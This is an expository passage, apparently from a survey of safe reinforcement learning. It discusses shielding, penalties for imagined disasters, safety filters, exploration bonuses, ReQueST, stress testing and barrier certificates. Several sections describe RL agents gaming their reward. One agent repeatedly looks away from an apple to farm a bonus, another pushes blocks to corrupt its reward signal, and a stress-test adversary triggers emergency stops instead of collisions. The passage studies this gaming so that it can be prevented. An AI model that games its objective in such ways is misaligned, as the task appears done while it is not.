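MBHI's check predicts what the current policy will do, while another family of methods tests whether a trusted backup controller could still rescue the agent after its next action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) introduced this as model predictive shielding. The program simulates one action from the learned policy, followed by the backup controller. If the backup controller can keep the system safe from there, the agent may carry out the action. Otherwise, the backup controller takes over immediately. In a driving robot, the backup controller can be the brakes, and *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) calls a state recoverable in this setting if the robot can safely brake to a stop.

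For the weakly accelerating puck, MBHI's ten-step check intervenes when a puck at top speed comes within 0.25 of the black area. A braking test would let the puck move more freely, intervening only when the distance fell below 0.169, which is one more step at top speed plus the braking distance. A safe ten-step rollout of the policy provides no evidence about step eleven, but the braking test also covers the time after the rollout ends, because a puck at rest outside the black area can stay there indefinitely.

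The braking test needs a longer rollout, though, because it has to follow the puck until it stops, which takes 14 steps in total. It also needs a backup controller and a region in which that controller is known to keep the system safe. Both are easy to provide for a puck but much harder for a robot that has to keep its balance. The hopping robot stood still because its backup was a simple controller for balancing near an upright position, and its safety system never found a moment when the learned policy could safely take over.

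Goodall uses this kind of test with a Gaussian process, a learned statistical model that attaches a margin of error to every prediction. For each future step, the program predicts a region that should contain the true state. It accepts an action only if all these regions are safe and the last one lies inside the backup controller's safe region. Predicting too few steps usually leaves the backup controller no time to recover, while extra steps beyond a certain point usually make no difference. The system caused some violations early in training, while the model was still inaccurate, but by the end it was fully safe in all ten test tasks.

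The same experiments provide some evidence for MBHI's decision to plan its replacement actions. A backup controller that only brakes can keep interrupting the agent without helping it make progress on the task. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) replaces it with a planner that looks for safe actions that also advance the task. Goodall tested both versions, giving each the true dynamics. Neither caused a violation by the end of training. The version with the planner earned more reward in all four tasks with obstacles, averaging 20.2 in one of them compared with −1.8 for the ordinary backup controller. The results varied a lot between the five training runs, and the planner did slightly worse in a task of driving a car up a hill.

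### Training on imagined disasters

Thomas and colleagues point out that running a planner at every step may be too slow for a robot that has to react in real time. Their method, Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO), instead uses the dynamics model to imagine rollouts and penalises disasters in them, so that the policy learns to avoid disasters before causing them in reality. SMBPO has no safety check when the agent acts.

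Thomas and colleagues call a state *irrecoverable* if it is not yet a disaster but every possible sequence of actions from it leads to one. For example, a car that is too close to a pedestrian to stop is in an irrecoverable state. Their method depends on the assumption that a disaster always follows within some fixed number of steps, H, of entering such a state. This is reasonable for a car or a falling robot, but less so for an aircraft that took off without enough fuel, which may fly normally for hours before it crashes.

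Given this assumption, they calculate how large the penalty must be. Suppose every reward lies between r_min and r_max, and that after a disaster the agent receives −C at every step forever. An agent that enters an irrecoverable state can at best collect r_max for H steps before the penalties begin. With discount factor γ, its return is at most

[ r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ ] / (1 − γ)

An agent that stays safe receives at least r_min at every step, so its return is at least r_min / (1 − γ). Safety is always the better choice if the second amount is larger than the first. Rearranging gives

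C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and γ = 0.99 and H = 10, the values that Thomas and colleagues used for the discount factor and the rollout length, then γᴴ is about 0.904, and the penalty C must exceed 1/0.904 − 1, or about 0.106. The agent receives this penalty at every step forever, so its discounted total at the moment of disaster is 0.106 / 0.01 = 10.6 points. In the ten steps before the disaster, the agent could have collected at most 9.6 points of discounted reward. Discounting the penalty over those same ten steps reduces it to 9.6 points, which exactly cancels that gain.

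The required penalty grows quickly if disasters take longer to arrive:

| Steps until disaster (H) | Minimum C per step | Total penalty at the disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.106 | 10.6 |
| 100 | 1.73 | 173 |
| 500 | 151 | 15,100 |

Discounting causes this growth. A disaster 500 steps away counts for less than 1% of its full weight, so the penalty has to be large enough to make up for that.

The calculation describes what an optimal policy would do, but a large enough penalty did not stop Saunders and colleagues' agents from forgetting. SMBPO should be less prone to this because it repeatedly runs the current policy in the dynamics model for ten steps, starting from states the agent has really visited. If the policy drifts back towards a disaster, these rollouts will contain new imagined disasters, provided the model predicts them correctly. Imagined transitions make up 90% of each batch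 of training data.

Thomas and colleagues also proved a result for imperfect models, assuming the true next state is always among those the ensemble predicts. The agent can then judge each action by the worst possibility in that set. If at least one action still looks as good as earning the minimum reward forever, the action with the highest worst-case value is safe. But in their experiments, judging actions by the worst case made the agent too cautious to explore, so they trained on the average across models instead, which the proof doesn't cover.

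The researchers tested SMBPO on four simulated robots. Three had to move forward without falling over, and the fourth had to run without its head touching the ground. The researchers removed the usual bonus for staying upright so that the task reward would not also teach safety. Over five training runs, SMBPO earned similar or better returns than four model-free safety methods, with far fewer violations. The same algorithm without the penalty learned about as fast but caused more violations, which suggests that the improvement came from the penalty and not just the model. Raising the penalty C above its calculated value reduced violations further but slowed learning.

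A later comparison supports these results but weakens the case for needing a dynamics model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction* (2022) tested SMBPO on the same kinds of robot and also found high returns with few violations. The paper's own model-free method, which learns to predict the risk of reaching an unsafe state, performed about as well overall. It did better on two robots and slightly worse on the other two, where it needed more examples of unsafe states early in training.

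The penalty calculation also assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result. Thomas and colleagues outline a version for environments with some randomness, but the algebra does not work as written. They define a safe action as one after which the agent can keep its risk of disaster below p, and an unsafe action as one that leads to disaster within H steps with probability at least q. The penalty formula holds only if its denominator, qγᴴ − p, is positive. But Thomas and colleagues also note that q cannot be larger than p, which makes the denominator negative. With rewards between 0 and 1, no penalty then satisfies their condition, because even the safe action may end in disaster in a random environment, so a larger penalty lowers that action's value too.

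## How does active exploration differ from passive safety inspection?

MBHI's imagined rollouts and HIRL's blocker are both used to decide whether to allow a proposed action, though the rollouts extend further into the future. Active exploration intervenes earlier by changing the rewards that the policy learns from, so the agent proposes different actions and the dynamics model learns from different data.

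### What inspection leaves out

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, give an exact definition of inspection at its best. A perfect *safety filter* is a function φ that takes the state s and the proposed action a, and returns the action φ(s, a) that the agent will carry out. It must satisfy two conditions:

- φ(s, a) is always safe, meaning that the agent can still avoid disaster forever afterwards.
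- If a is already safe, φ(s, a) = a.

This definition doesn't include what the agent still has to learn. Suppose the floor is sticky in a corner well away from the black area. A puck that stays on familiar floor never proposes a dangerous action, so the filter never intervenes, and the dynamics model never learns about the corner. An agent with an exploration bonus would go there because the models in its ensemble make different predictions about what would happen.

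Inspection has some effect on the data the agent collects. When a filter blocks an action, the agent never observes the result, and a penalty like HIRL's trains the agent to stop proposing that action. But these effects only steer the agent away from certain actions. In an environment with no disasters, a perfect filter would never block anything, while an exploration bonus would still change where the agent went.

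A safety filter trained with a longer look-ahead still steers the agent away from uncertainty, whereas an exploration bonus steers it towards uncertainty. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) train the Dyna-SAuR filter on long imagined rollouts. At each state, the filter sorts actions into allowed and forbidden, and replaces a forbidden action with the nearest allowed one. In training, it earns 1 point for every imagined step that is both safe and low in model uncertainty, and loses 100 points if it lets the agent leave that region. Frauenknecht and colleagues describe a sister method, UPSi, which also avoids failures and uncertain regions, but plans at each decision instead of learning a filter in advance.

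The region where Dyna-SAuR's model predicts well grows during training, but only as a by-product. The agent pursues its reward up to the edge of the region, the new data improve the model there, and the next filter is less strict. This worked well when the task was to drive a cart to a goal near the end of its track while balancing a pole. The first data came from around the middle of the track, and the agent extended its range to the goal with at most one failure per training run. With a simulated walking robot, which has 17 state variables instead of four, performance was good but stopped improving. Eisele and colleagues list inefficient expansion in such large spaces as a limitation of their method and suggest active exploration as a remedy. They haven't tested it, so the stalled progress is only indirect evidence that an exploration bonus would help.

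### Does inspection hold the agent back?

Oh and colleagues prove that an agent learning behind a perfect safety filter, using an algorithm that would normally converge, ends up with the same return as the best safe policy. In their simulated tests, filtered agents had no safety violations during training and finished at least as well as unfiltered ones.

But *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) warns that safety filters can lead to "arbitrarily bad exploration". The two claims are compatible. The proof assumes a perfect filter, which requires knowing in advance which states are safe and how the system moves between them. It also concerns the policy the agent eventually reaches, however long that takes. An agent that learns its dynamics model from scratch has no such filter, and the quality of its safety check depends on the data it collects.

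As and colleagues tested how much the choice of data matters in three navigation tasks that gave the agent no reward for progress towards the goal. Their method, ActSafe, first explored where its model was uncertain, subject to a safety constraint, and then pursued the reward. It did much better in all three tasks than a version that pursued the reward from the start.

### MBHI's exploration bonus

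MBHI adds an *exploration bonus* to its safety check. The bonus is the variance of the ensemble's predictions for the next state:

b(s, a) = Var[ f₁(s, a), f₂(s, a), f₃(s, a), f₄(s, a) ]

This bonus would be dangerous on its own. Cowen-Rivers, Moens and colleagues (2020) explain in *SAMBA* that an agent that avoids unsafe regions collects little data in them, so its model stays most uncertain there. The better the agent avoids danger, the more a plain uncertainty bonus rewards it for going back. When they mapped such a bonus over the states of two simulated pendulum systems, it was highest mostly in the unsafe regions.

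Xu and colleagues therefore multiply the bonus by a mask that shrinks as the blockers' estimated disaster probability p rises:

masked bonus = (1 − p)ᵏ × b(s, a)

With an exponent k of 2, the bonus keeps 81% of its size at p = 0.1, 25% at p = 0.5 and 1% at p = 0.9.

Even a reduction to 1% may not be enough. In the puck example, the ensemble's variance near the black area was about 400 times that on familiar floor. If p is 0.9 near the black area, the masked bonus there is 400 × 0.01 = 4 times that on familiar floor, so the agent earns a larger bonus by heading towards the danger. An exponent of 4 would reduce this ratio to 0.04. The right exponent therefore depends on how much more uncertain the model is near danger, which changes as the agent learns.

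The mask also covers only one step, while the safety check covers ten. When the puck with weak acceleration is between 0.025 and 0.144 from the black area and heading straight for it at top speed, a collision is already unavoidable. The next state still looks safe, however, so the mask barely reduces the bonus. MBHI relies on its ten-step check to keep the puck out of such states.

A weight λ sets how much the masked bonus counts compared with the task reward. It adapts during training between 0, where the agent pursues only the task, and 0.5. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, λ fell towards zero for the puck and the robot arm but not for the four-legged robot. This is probably because the puck and the arm move in simple ways that the ensemble soon learns, after which exploring brings little benefit. The four-legged robot has many joints to coordinate and keeps reaching states that its model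 hasn't learned well.

Once λ is close to zero, MBHI is a reward-seeking agent with a safety check that looks far ahead. In its simpler tasks, active exploration therefore happens mainly early in training, and after that, safety depends on inspection.

### A bonus that fades away from the data

SAMBA solves the same problem without using a blocker to identify danger. For each possible state and action, it measures how much the model's prediction would change, on average, if one past observation were removed from the training data. This score is high only fairly close to places the agent has already visited, because removing one observation changes almost nothing far from all the data. A separate constraint limits the average cost of the worst outcomes, which should keep most of those places safe.

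Cowen-Rivers and colleagues compared SAMBA with a similar model-based learner that had a safety constraint but no exploration score. The table shows the total safety cost during training, which increases with the time spent in the unsafe region:

| Task | Without the exploration score | SAMBA |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 20 | 10 |
| Cart with double pendulum | 62 | 54 |
| Robot arm | 370 | 230 |

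SAMBA also needed slightly fewer samples in the first two tasks and the same number in the third. So exploring on purpose did not make training more dangerous here, and may have made it safer. But SAMBA still entered the unsafe region in every task, so it would be unsuitable where a single entry is a disaster.

The score will also encourage the agent to return to unsafe states if the early data happen to include many of them. MBHI's mask avoids this as long as its blockers correctly identify dangerous states.

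### Three activities that are easy to confuse

When MBHI explores the real environment, it favours places that are uncertain and apparently safe. It encounters disasters in imagined rollouts, where it only follows its current policy, so it would be misleading to describe it as "seeking out disasters". The exception is the labelling phase before normal training, when the agent was free to attempt disasters under human oversight.

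Three different activities tend to get mixed up:

| Activity | Where it takes place | What it provides | Cost of a wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving the model in safe regions | Real environment | Better predictions where the agent already operates | Usually small |
| Enlarging the region known to be safe | Real environment, near the edge of that region | Access to new states and policies | Possibly a real disaster |
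| Disaster search | Inside the model | Examples of behaviour that ends in disaster | A false alarm or a missed danger |

MBHI's masked bonus mainly improves the model in safe regions. ActSafe does this too, but uses the improved model to show that more policies are safe. ReQueST, which generates imagined behaviour for a person to label, searches for disasters.

The activities depend on one another. A disaster search can find only disasters the model can represent, and the model is learned from real data. If the model wrongly predicts that the puck can brake on ice, an optimiser could run a million imagined episodes without discovering that the puck slides into the black area.

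### Avoiding danger and learning about it

To predict disasters, the model needs to be accurate in the states just before them. But the mask discourages the agent from collecting data in those states, and the safety check then blocks many of the remaining visits.

This does little harm on a uniform floor, where the model can learn all it needs at a safe distance. But many dangers involve a change in how things move. A car that has only driven on dry roads has no data on how it brakes on ice, and a robot that has never stumbled has little data on how to recover its balance.

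Yang and colleagues prove a general version of this point. An agent that collects data only inside its safe region can enlarge that region only if the data also reduce its uncertainty outside it. This requires some continuity in how the world behaves, so they assume that similar actions in similar states have similar results, with a fixed limit L on how quickly the results can change. If L is 1 and the agent has seen where a push takes the puck from the edge of the safe region, the same push from 0.01 further out must take it to within 0.01 of that place. A sheet of ice starting exactly at the edge would break this assumption.

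Even with continuity, the agent may have to stop exploring too early. Data from inside the safe region may no longer be enough to predict what happens just outside it, and going there to find out isn't safe. The region the agent can use then stays smaller than the region that is actually safe.

The mask can also preserve a blocker's mistakes. If the blockers wrongly give a harmless corridor a disaster probability of 0.9, the agent has almost no incentive to explore the corridor, and the safety check blocks any attempt to enter. The agent therefore never collects the experience that could correct the mistake.

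Xu and colleagues' results don't show how serious these problems are. The initial random actions, taken before the mask took effect, may already have given the model data from near the obstacle. A fair test would remove all such data and measure how much worse the agent's predictions became.

### Can other data fill the gap?

Data about danger can come from sources other than the agent's own exploration. People can label dangerous states, recorded logs may contain past accidents, and a simulator can produce as many accidents as needed.

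Human labels train the blockers to recognize unacceptable states, but the dynamics model needs recorded transitions, because a label on a picture of a car in a ditch contains no information about how the car skidded there.

Xu and colleagues mention historical logs as a possible source of transitions, but the logs may not cover the right situations. Yang and colleagues make this objection to an earlier method that learned its safe region from recorded data, since such data are often scarce in tasks where safety matters most.

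Recent methods need a lot of initial data. Dyna-SAuR started with 30,000 steps for the cart and 4,000,000 for the walking robot, which is 100 times as many as it collects in each later round of training. Eisele and colleagues recorded these steps without any safety constraint, replacing every second action with a random one, and began counting failures only afterwards. ActSafe's experiments with camera images began with 200,000 steps in which safety didn't count. ActSafe argues that a real agent could collect its first data under supervision. That is reasonable, but part of the danger now falls in this initial phase, which the safety results leave out.

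Training a world model on logs that contain only successes can make it predict success for actions that would fail. *World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), from a different group than MBHI, tested this on a real robot arm that had to pick up a cup and put it down elsewhere. A world model was trained further on successful demonstrations, then used to predict the results of 30 action sequences that had failed in reality. In 27 cases, the predicted images were closer to a recorded success than to the recorded failure. Such a model would be useless for a safety check because almost any action would pass.

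*Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) offers some evidence on the other side. Its world model, Prophet, generated realistic failures, such as an arm stopping short of its target, after further training on only successful demonstrations. But a safety check depends on how often the model predicts a failure when the real action would fail, which the example rollouts don't measure.

Adding failures to the data helps, but how much depends on which failures are added. Xu, Hu and colleagues changed successful demonstrations partway through, for instance by loosening the grip or releasing the object early. They ran each altered version to see whether it failed, and trained the model on the results. The number of failures that the model mistook for successes on the real arm fell from 27 out of 30 to 10, or to 12 in a second training run.

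In simulation, they compared these altered demonstrations with an equal number of failures that the robot's own policy happened to produce. The average difference between the model's scores for successful and failing actions was 0.124 with the altered demonstrations but only 0.014 with the ordinary failures. An altered demonstration gives the model two different outcomes from the same starting point, so the model has to learn which action changed the outcome. An ordinary log of accidents rarely contains such pairs.

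The improvement had limits. In the group of simulated tasks that supplied the altered demonstrations, the model wrongly predicted failure for 38% of successful actions, up from 31%. Its improvement in telling success from failure carried over to two other groups of tasks, but not to a third group of longer tasks, where it remained no better than chance. Learning from failures in one task therefore doesn't reliably help a model predict failures in another.

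In *WorldGuide*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found an easier way to collect failures. They added noise to a simulated robot's controls, moved objects around and scripted mistakes, which mostly produced crude errors such as knocking things over. They also ran half-trained versions of the robot's policy, whose failures were closer to success, such as a grasp that just misses. For their real-robot experiments, they used 60 failed attempts alongside 300 expert demonstrations.

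Both groups could produce failures on purpose because a fumbled cup does no lasting harm. Nobody can collect 60 real examples of a car hitting a pedestrian, let alone pair each one with a near miss from the same starting point. For such disasters, the examples have to come from past accidents, which rarely cover every situation, or from a simulator. But a simulator helps only if it is accurate near the danger, and checking that requires some of the real data that the agent is meant to avoid collecting.

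## Can an agent search its model for disasters on purpose?

MBHI's imagined rollouts only follow its current policy, whereas a disaster search adjusts an imagined sequence of behaviour until the model predicts a bad outcome. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced one such method, ReQueST ("reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization"). A person labels the imagined behaviour, and the agent learns what to avoid before it starts the task in the real environment.

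### How ReQueST works

The agent begins without knowing how its environment responds, what earns reward or which states are unsafe. The user knows the rewards and the dangers, but their time is expensive, so the program has to choose its questions carefully. The user first supplies a few labelled demonstrations, which don't need to be good ones. Then the method runs as follows:

1. The agent acts at random in the real environment, and the program trains a generative model on the results. This is a dynamics model combined with a model of where episodes start, so it can estimate the probability p(τ) of a whole trajectory τ.
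2. An optimiser produces four imagined trajectories, one for each of four search objectives.
3. The user labels every transition in them as good, unsafe or neutral.
4. The program retrains an ensemble of four classifiers on all the labels so far. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the user is satisfied with what the classifiers have learned.
5. The agent acts in the real environment, using model-predictive control to plan for the highest predicted reward.

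The predicted reward R̂ is the sum of each label's fixed value multiplied by the probability the classifiers give that label. In a navigation task, Reddy and colleagues set the values at 1 for good, −10 for unsafe and 0 for neutral. If the classifiers give a transition a 60% chance of being good and a 10% chance of being unsafe, its predicted reward is 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4, so the agent would tend to avoid it.

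Without some restriction, the optimiser could produce behaviour that is physically impossible, or images that nobody could interpret. ReQueST therefore looks for the trajectory that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

J is the search objective, and λ sets how much weight realism gets. Suppose trajectory A scores 5 points more than trajectory B on J, but the generative model rates A 1,000 times less probable. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9, so with λ = 0.1, A loses only 0.69 points relative to B, and the optimiser chooses A. With λ = 1, A loses 6.9 points, and the optimiser chooses B. In the strictest setting, which Reddy and colleagues write as λ = ∞, every imagined state has to follow from the previous one according to the dynamics model.

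### Four search objectives

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on Car Racing, a video game seen from above, in which driving onto new road is good and leaving the road is unsafe. The four objectives produced quite different behaviour:

| Search objective | What the imagined car did | What the labels can correct |
|---|---|---|
| High uncertainty | Drove to the edge of the road and slowed down | Disagreement between the classifiers |
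| High predicted reward | Drove along the road and took a turn | Bad behaviour that the classifiers rate as good |
| Low predicted reward | Left the road as quickly as possible | A shortage of unsafe examples |
| Novelty | Stayed still | Gaps in the labelled data |

The low-reward objective searches for disasters because unsafe transitions have the lowest reward. A trajectory that minimises total reward spends as many steps as possible where the classifiers predict danger with the highest probability. The user then confirms or corrects those predictions. This provides many unsafe examples, which a blocker trained on ordinary behaviour lacks, but it works only once the classifiers can recognise some dangers. Finding a completely unknown danger depends more on the searches for uncertainty and novelty.

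The high-reward objective exposes *reward hacking*, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. If the classifiers wrongly give a high reward to useless or dangerous behaviour, an agent trained on their predictions would tend to learn it. The optimiser also tends to find this behaviour, but only in the model, so the user can correct the mistake before the agent acts on it.

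### A trap on the far side of the map

The navigation task takes place on a square map with sides of length 1. The goal is towards the lower left and the trap towards the upper right. In training, the agent starts in the lower left corner, far from the trap. In testing, it starts in the upper right corner and has to find its way around the trap.

The agent moves at most 0.01 per step, and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps. A random walk of that length typically ends within 0.01 × √1,000 ≈ 0.32 of its starting point, while the opposite corner is 1.41 away. An agent that learns only from its training episodes will therefore rarely see the trap. Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with two such agents, one acting at random and the other pursuing its predicted reward. Neither learned to recognise any unsafe states, and in testing they ended up in the trap 75% of the time. ReQueST's classifiers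 recognised every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap.

The task also produced an example of reward hacking. The demonstrations showed neutral states near the start and good ones further up and to the right, so the classifiers at first predicted that going further in that direction would be even better. The high-reward search placed the imagined agent in the upper right corner, and the user labelled that state neutral. The label corrected the error, which remained in the other two methods.

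However, the navigation task is a weak test of searching a learned model. Reddy and colleagues wrote the dynamics by hand instead of learning them, and set λ to 0. Each imagined trajectory was a single jump from the starting corner to any point on the map, although a real agent would need dozens of steps to reach most points. The experiment therefore shows the value of asking the user about places the agent has not visited, but not that a learned model can predict what happens there.

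The disaster search also made little difference in this task. When the researchers removed one objective at a time, performance fell only without the uncertainty search. This makes sense, since the trap was unknown at first and the uncertainty search later concentrated on its boundary.

### Where the disaster search helped

Car Racing is a better test because the program learned its world model from images, and every imagined trajectory had to follow that model for 50 steps. Removing the low-reward search hurt performance the most in this environment, because unsafe states were rare in ordinary driving and the other three objectives did not supply enough of them. ReQueST also did much better than a version that showed the user random trajectories from the same world model, so the improvement came from the search and not just from having a model.

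The results depend on how different the test is from training. When Reddy and colleagues started the navigation agents in the same place as in training, ReQueST did no better than learning from real trajectories. Nor did it do better in a digit-recognition task when the test used the training digits. But ReQueST had an advantage in Car Racing, where training and test conditions were the same. The agents that learned from real driving rarely left the road, so their classifiers saw few unsafe examples. Searching a model therefore seems most useful when ordinary experience leaves out something important, either because conditions will change or because the danger is rare.

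All of these results come from three random seeds and simulated users, programs that labelled every transition according to the true rewards. A real person would make mistakes, especially with blurry images. The initial random actions are also risky, as they are in MBHI. Reddy and colleagues point out that many later tasks can reuse the data from these actions, and suggest safe expert demonstrations as an alternative to acting randomly.

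### Real people and a three-dimensional world

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, used both real users and safe demonstrations. Their simulated agent sees through a camera and collects three apples, one of them behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. The arena has no walls, and falling off the edge counts as unsafe.

Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring the arena while trying not to fall, producing about 10 million frames for training the world model. Contractors then spent another 10 hours drawing *reward sketches*, curves that rate the agent's behaviour from moment to moment in a short imagined clip. The first 500 clips showed random behaviour. The next 200 came from searches for the highest and lowest predicted reward, the only two of ReQueST's objectives that the researchers kept.

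The agent ate two of the three apples on average. An agent moving at random ate one, and fell in about half of its episodes. A model-free agent learned to eat all three, but only after falling more than 900 times, even in the best case. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, depending on the size of the arena, all of them mistakes by the contractors.

Rahtz and colleagues then removed every recording that contained a fall, retrained the world model and collected new sketches. The final agent was about as safe as before, which is encouraging for learning about danger without visiting it. This was probably because the contractors had instructions to give the lowest rating as soon as the agent came close to the edge. The world model only had to predict the approach to the edge, which it could learn from safe recordings, rather than the fall itself.

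Some dangers come without such warning. Rahtz and colleagues describe a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, where the situation can go from safe to disastrous almost instantly. They suggest learning from plastic cups instead, in the hope that the model generalises.

In a second set of arenas, the distance between two red blocks encoded the reward, so an agent could corrupt its reward by pushing them. The model-free agent pushed the blocks apart and barely did the task. ReQueST's agent learned from the sketches to avoid the blocks and was the only agent that could do the task, though it still touched them fairly often in the smaller arenas.

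Searching the reward model did not prevent every kind of reward hacking. The sketches rewarded the agent for being near an apple, so an agent following them would stop beside it without eating it. To fix this, the researchers added a bonus of 100 points whenever the predicted reward rose above 0.7 and then dropped sharply, as it does when an apple disappears. The agent sometimes collected this bonus by walking up to an apple, then repeatedly turning away and looking back. The high-reward search optimised only the reward model's output, not the bonus, so nothing steered it towards this behaviour.

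The world model was also too inaccurate to check the finished agent. Apples flickered in and out of view, and long rollouts sometimes turned into a jumble of colours. So Rahtz and colleagues had to choose the reward model's settings by testing agents in the true environment. If falls did real harm, this testing would risk the disasters the method is meant to prevent. Planning was also slow, taking 15 minutes to compute an episode of about 15 seconds, even with the work spread over 50 machines.

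### Why random testing misses rare disasters

An engineer can test a finished agent by running it many times in a good simulator and counting its failures, but this works poorly when failures are rare. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained simulated humanoid robots to stand without falling. A typical one fell about once in 110,000 episodes.

If the probability of failure is p, the chance that N random episodes contain no failure is (1 − p)ᴺ, which is close to e^(−pN) when p is small. For the humanoid, this gives:

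| Test episodes | Chance of seeing no fall |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 91% |
| 110,000 | 37% |
| 300,000 | 6.5% |
| 330,000 | 5% |

An engineer who ran 10,000 tests would probably conclude that the robot never falls. Even 300,000 tests, more than the number of episodes used to train it, would leave a 6.5% chance of seeing no falls. In general, a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure takes about 3/p episodes, where p is the probability of failure in each episode. For a car that crashes once in 100 million miles, it takes about 300 million miles of driving.

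### Learning where an agent is likely to fail

Uesato and colleagues found failures much faster by choosing the starting conditions. An agent fails often early in training, and the researchers assumed that the finished agent fails in similar situations. They trained a network on records from earlier versions of the agent to predict the probability of failure from each starting condition. To find a failure, they drew 10,000 starting poses for the humanoid robot, ran the agent only from the pose with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the robot fell. They did the same for a driving task, drawing 1,000 race tracks at a time.

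The table gives the median number of episodes before the first failure, across five agents for each task:

| Task | Random testing | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
| Driving without hitting a wall | 1,000 | 5 |
| Standing without falling | 110,000 | 33 |

For the humanoid, this reduced the expected time from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

A simpler approach was to repeat the starting conditions that had caused failures in training. It often beat random testing, but one humanoid had learned to handle all of those conditions and still fell when started from others. The predictor would similarly give little help with a kind of failure that the earlier agents never showed. It also needs many failures to learn from, and in safe exploration these would have to come from a simulator or imagined rollouts.

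The same predictor can help estimate how often an agent fails. The program tests risky starting conditions more often than they occur naturally, then gives each failure less weight to correct for this. If it tests a certain pose 100 times as often as it would normally occur, each fall from that pose counts as 1/100 of a fall. This method needed 15,000 episodes to estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence, while random testing needed 510,000. But the estimate is reliable only if the program tests all the important kinds of failure often enough. If the predictor gives a dangerous pose a very low risk, a limited number of tests will usually miss it and the estimate will be too low.

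### The most likely way to fail

A failure can also depend on what happens during an episode. In *adaptive stress testing*, a second agent controls disturbances such as gusts of wind or a pedestrian's movements, and learns by reinforcement learning to make the system fail in simulation. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, presents this as a search for the most likely path to a failure, which requires no knowledge of how the system works internally. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) gives the formal version:

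maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ) subject to sₜ ∈ E

Here the actions a are the disturbances and E is the set of failures. Suppose the puck would enter the black area after either one freak gust with a probability of 1 in 100,000 or four ordinary gusts in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 10. If the ordinary gusts are independent, their combined probability is 1 in 10,000, ten times that of the freak gust, so an engineer should deal with them first. ReQueST's realism term also favours probable trajectories, but its purpose is to keep the questions understandable.

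One early use of the method was on a prototype system for preventing mid-air collisions, and *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies it to maritime systems. Lee also describes a version that looks for failures that occur in one system but not in another, which helps check whether an update has introduced new problems.

In *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) explain that an adversary rewarded for choosing likely disturbances may learn to choose only those and never find a failure. Engineers often prevent this by also rewarding the adversary for getting closer to a failure, for instance by reducing the distance between a car and a pedestrian. Koren and Kochenderfer instead used the exploration algorithm Go-Explore, which found failures without this extra reward in scenarios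 that other methods could not solve.

Another problem is that engineers learn little from some failures. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that the method tends to find accidents no driver could have avoided, and to find the same types repeatedly. When they added knowledge about driving to the reward, the method found a more varied and useful set of failures. *ProbeAgent* (2026), which tests AI agents on tasks with checkable results, likewise counts distinct failure modes instead of individual failures.

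Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, found that the adversary can hack its reward. They tested a factory robot by training a simulated worker to cause collisions with it. The worker earned a little reward for being close to the moving robot and much more for a collision. It often stepped in front of the robot to trigger an emergency stop, walked away so that the robot would restart, and repeated this until time ran out instead of causing a collision. Rewarding only the most dangerous moment of each episode solved the problem. With this change, the search found more collisions than random testing in 24 of 27 comparisons.

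### Searching for holes in a safety certificate

The methods above look for failures and leave someone to fix them. Luo and Ma (2021), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, put the search inside the training process. Their algorithm, CRABS, learns a *barrier certificate*, a function h that is zero or higher in states it certifies as safe and negative elsewhere. The certificate must meet three conditions:

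- h is at least 0 at the starting state.
- h is below 0 in every disaster state.
- If h is at least 0 in one state, it is also at least 0 in every next state that the ensemble predicts under the current policy.

If the true next state is always among the predictions, these conditions mean the agent starts in the certified region, never leaves it and never meets a disaster there. Luo and Ma build the first two conditions into the formula for h. To enforce the third, an optimiser searches the certified region for the state whose predicted next state has the lowest h. If this search finds a violation, training changes both the certificate and the policy to remove it.

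The search might first find a certified state in which the puck is just outside the black area and moving towards it at top speed. The model predicts that the puck will enter the area on the next step, so training removes this state from the certified region. The state one step earlier now leads out of the region, so the search finds that one next. If the policy brakes as hard as it can, this continues until the region excludes every state at top speed within the braking distance of 0.144. Repeated one-step predictions therefore identify the point of no return without a person labelling it.

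The agent then explores by adding noise to its policy, and takes an action only if the ensemble predicts that the action will keep it in the certified region. If none of the sampled actions passes, it uses the certified policy without noise. (The published pseudocode accepts actions that lead to an h as low as −1, but the safety argument holds only if h is at least 0.) The new data improve the dynamics model, so the next certificate can cover more states.

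Luo and Ma tested CRABS on four pole-balancing tasks, most of which reward the agent for getting close to the safety limit. CRABS caused no violations in four training runs per task. The four other algorithms caused many, including at least 80 unsafe episodes in the simplest environment, because they had to see unsafe behaviour to learn about it. A version of CRABS with a handwritten certificate also caused many violations and earned little reward, so the learned certificate was important to the result.

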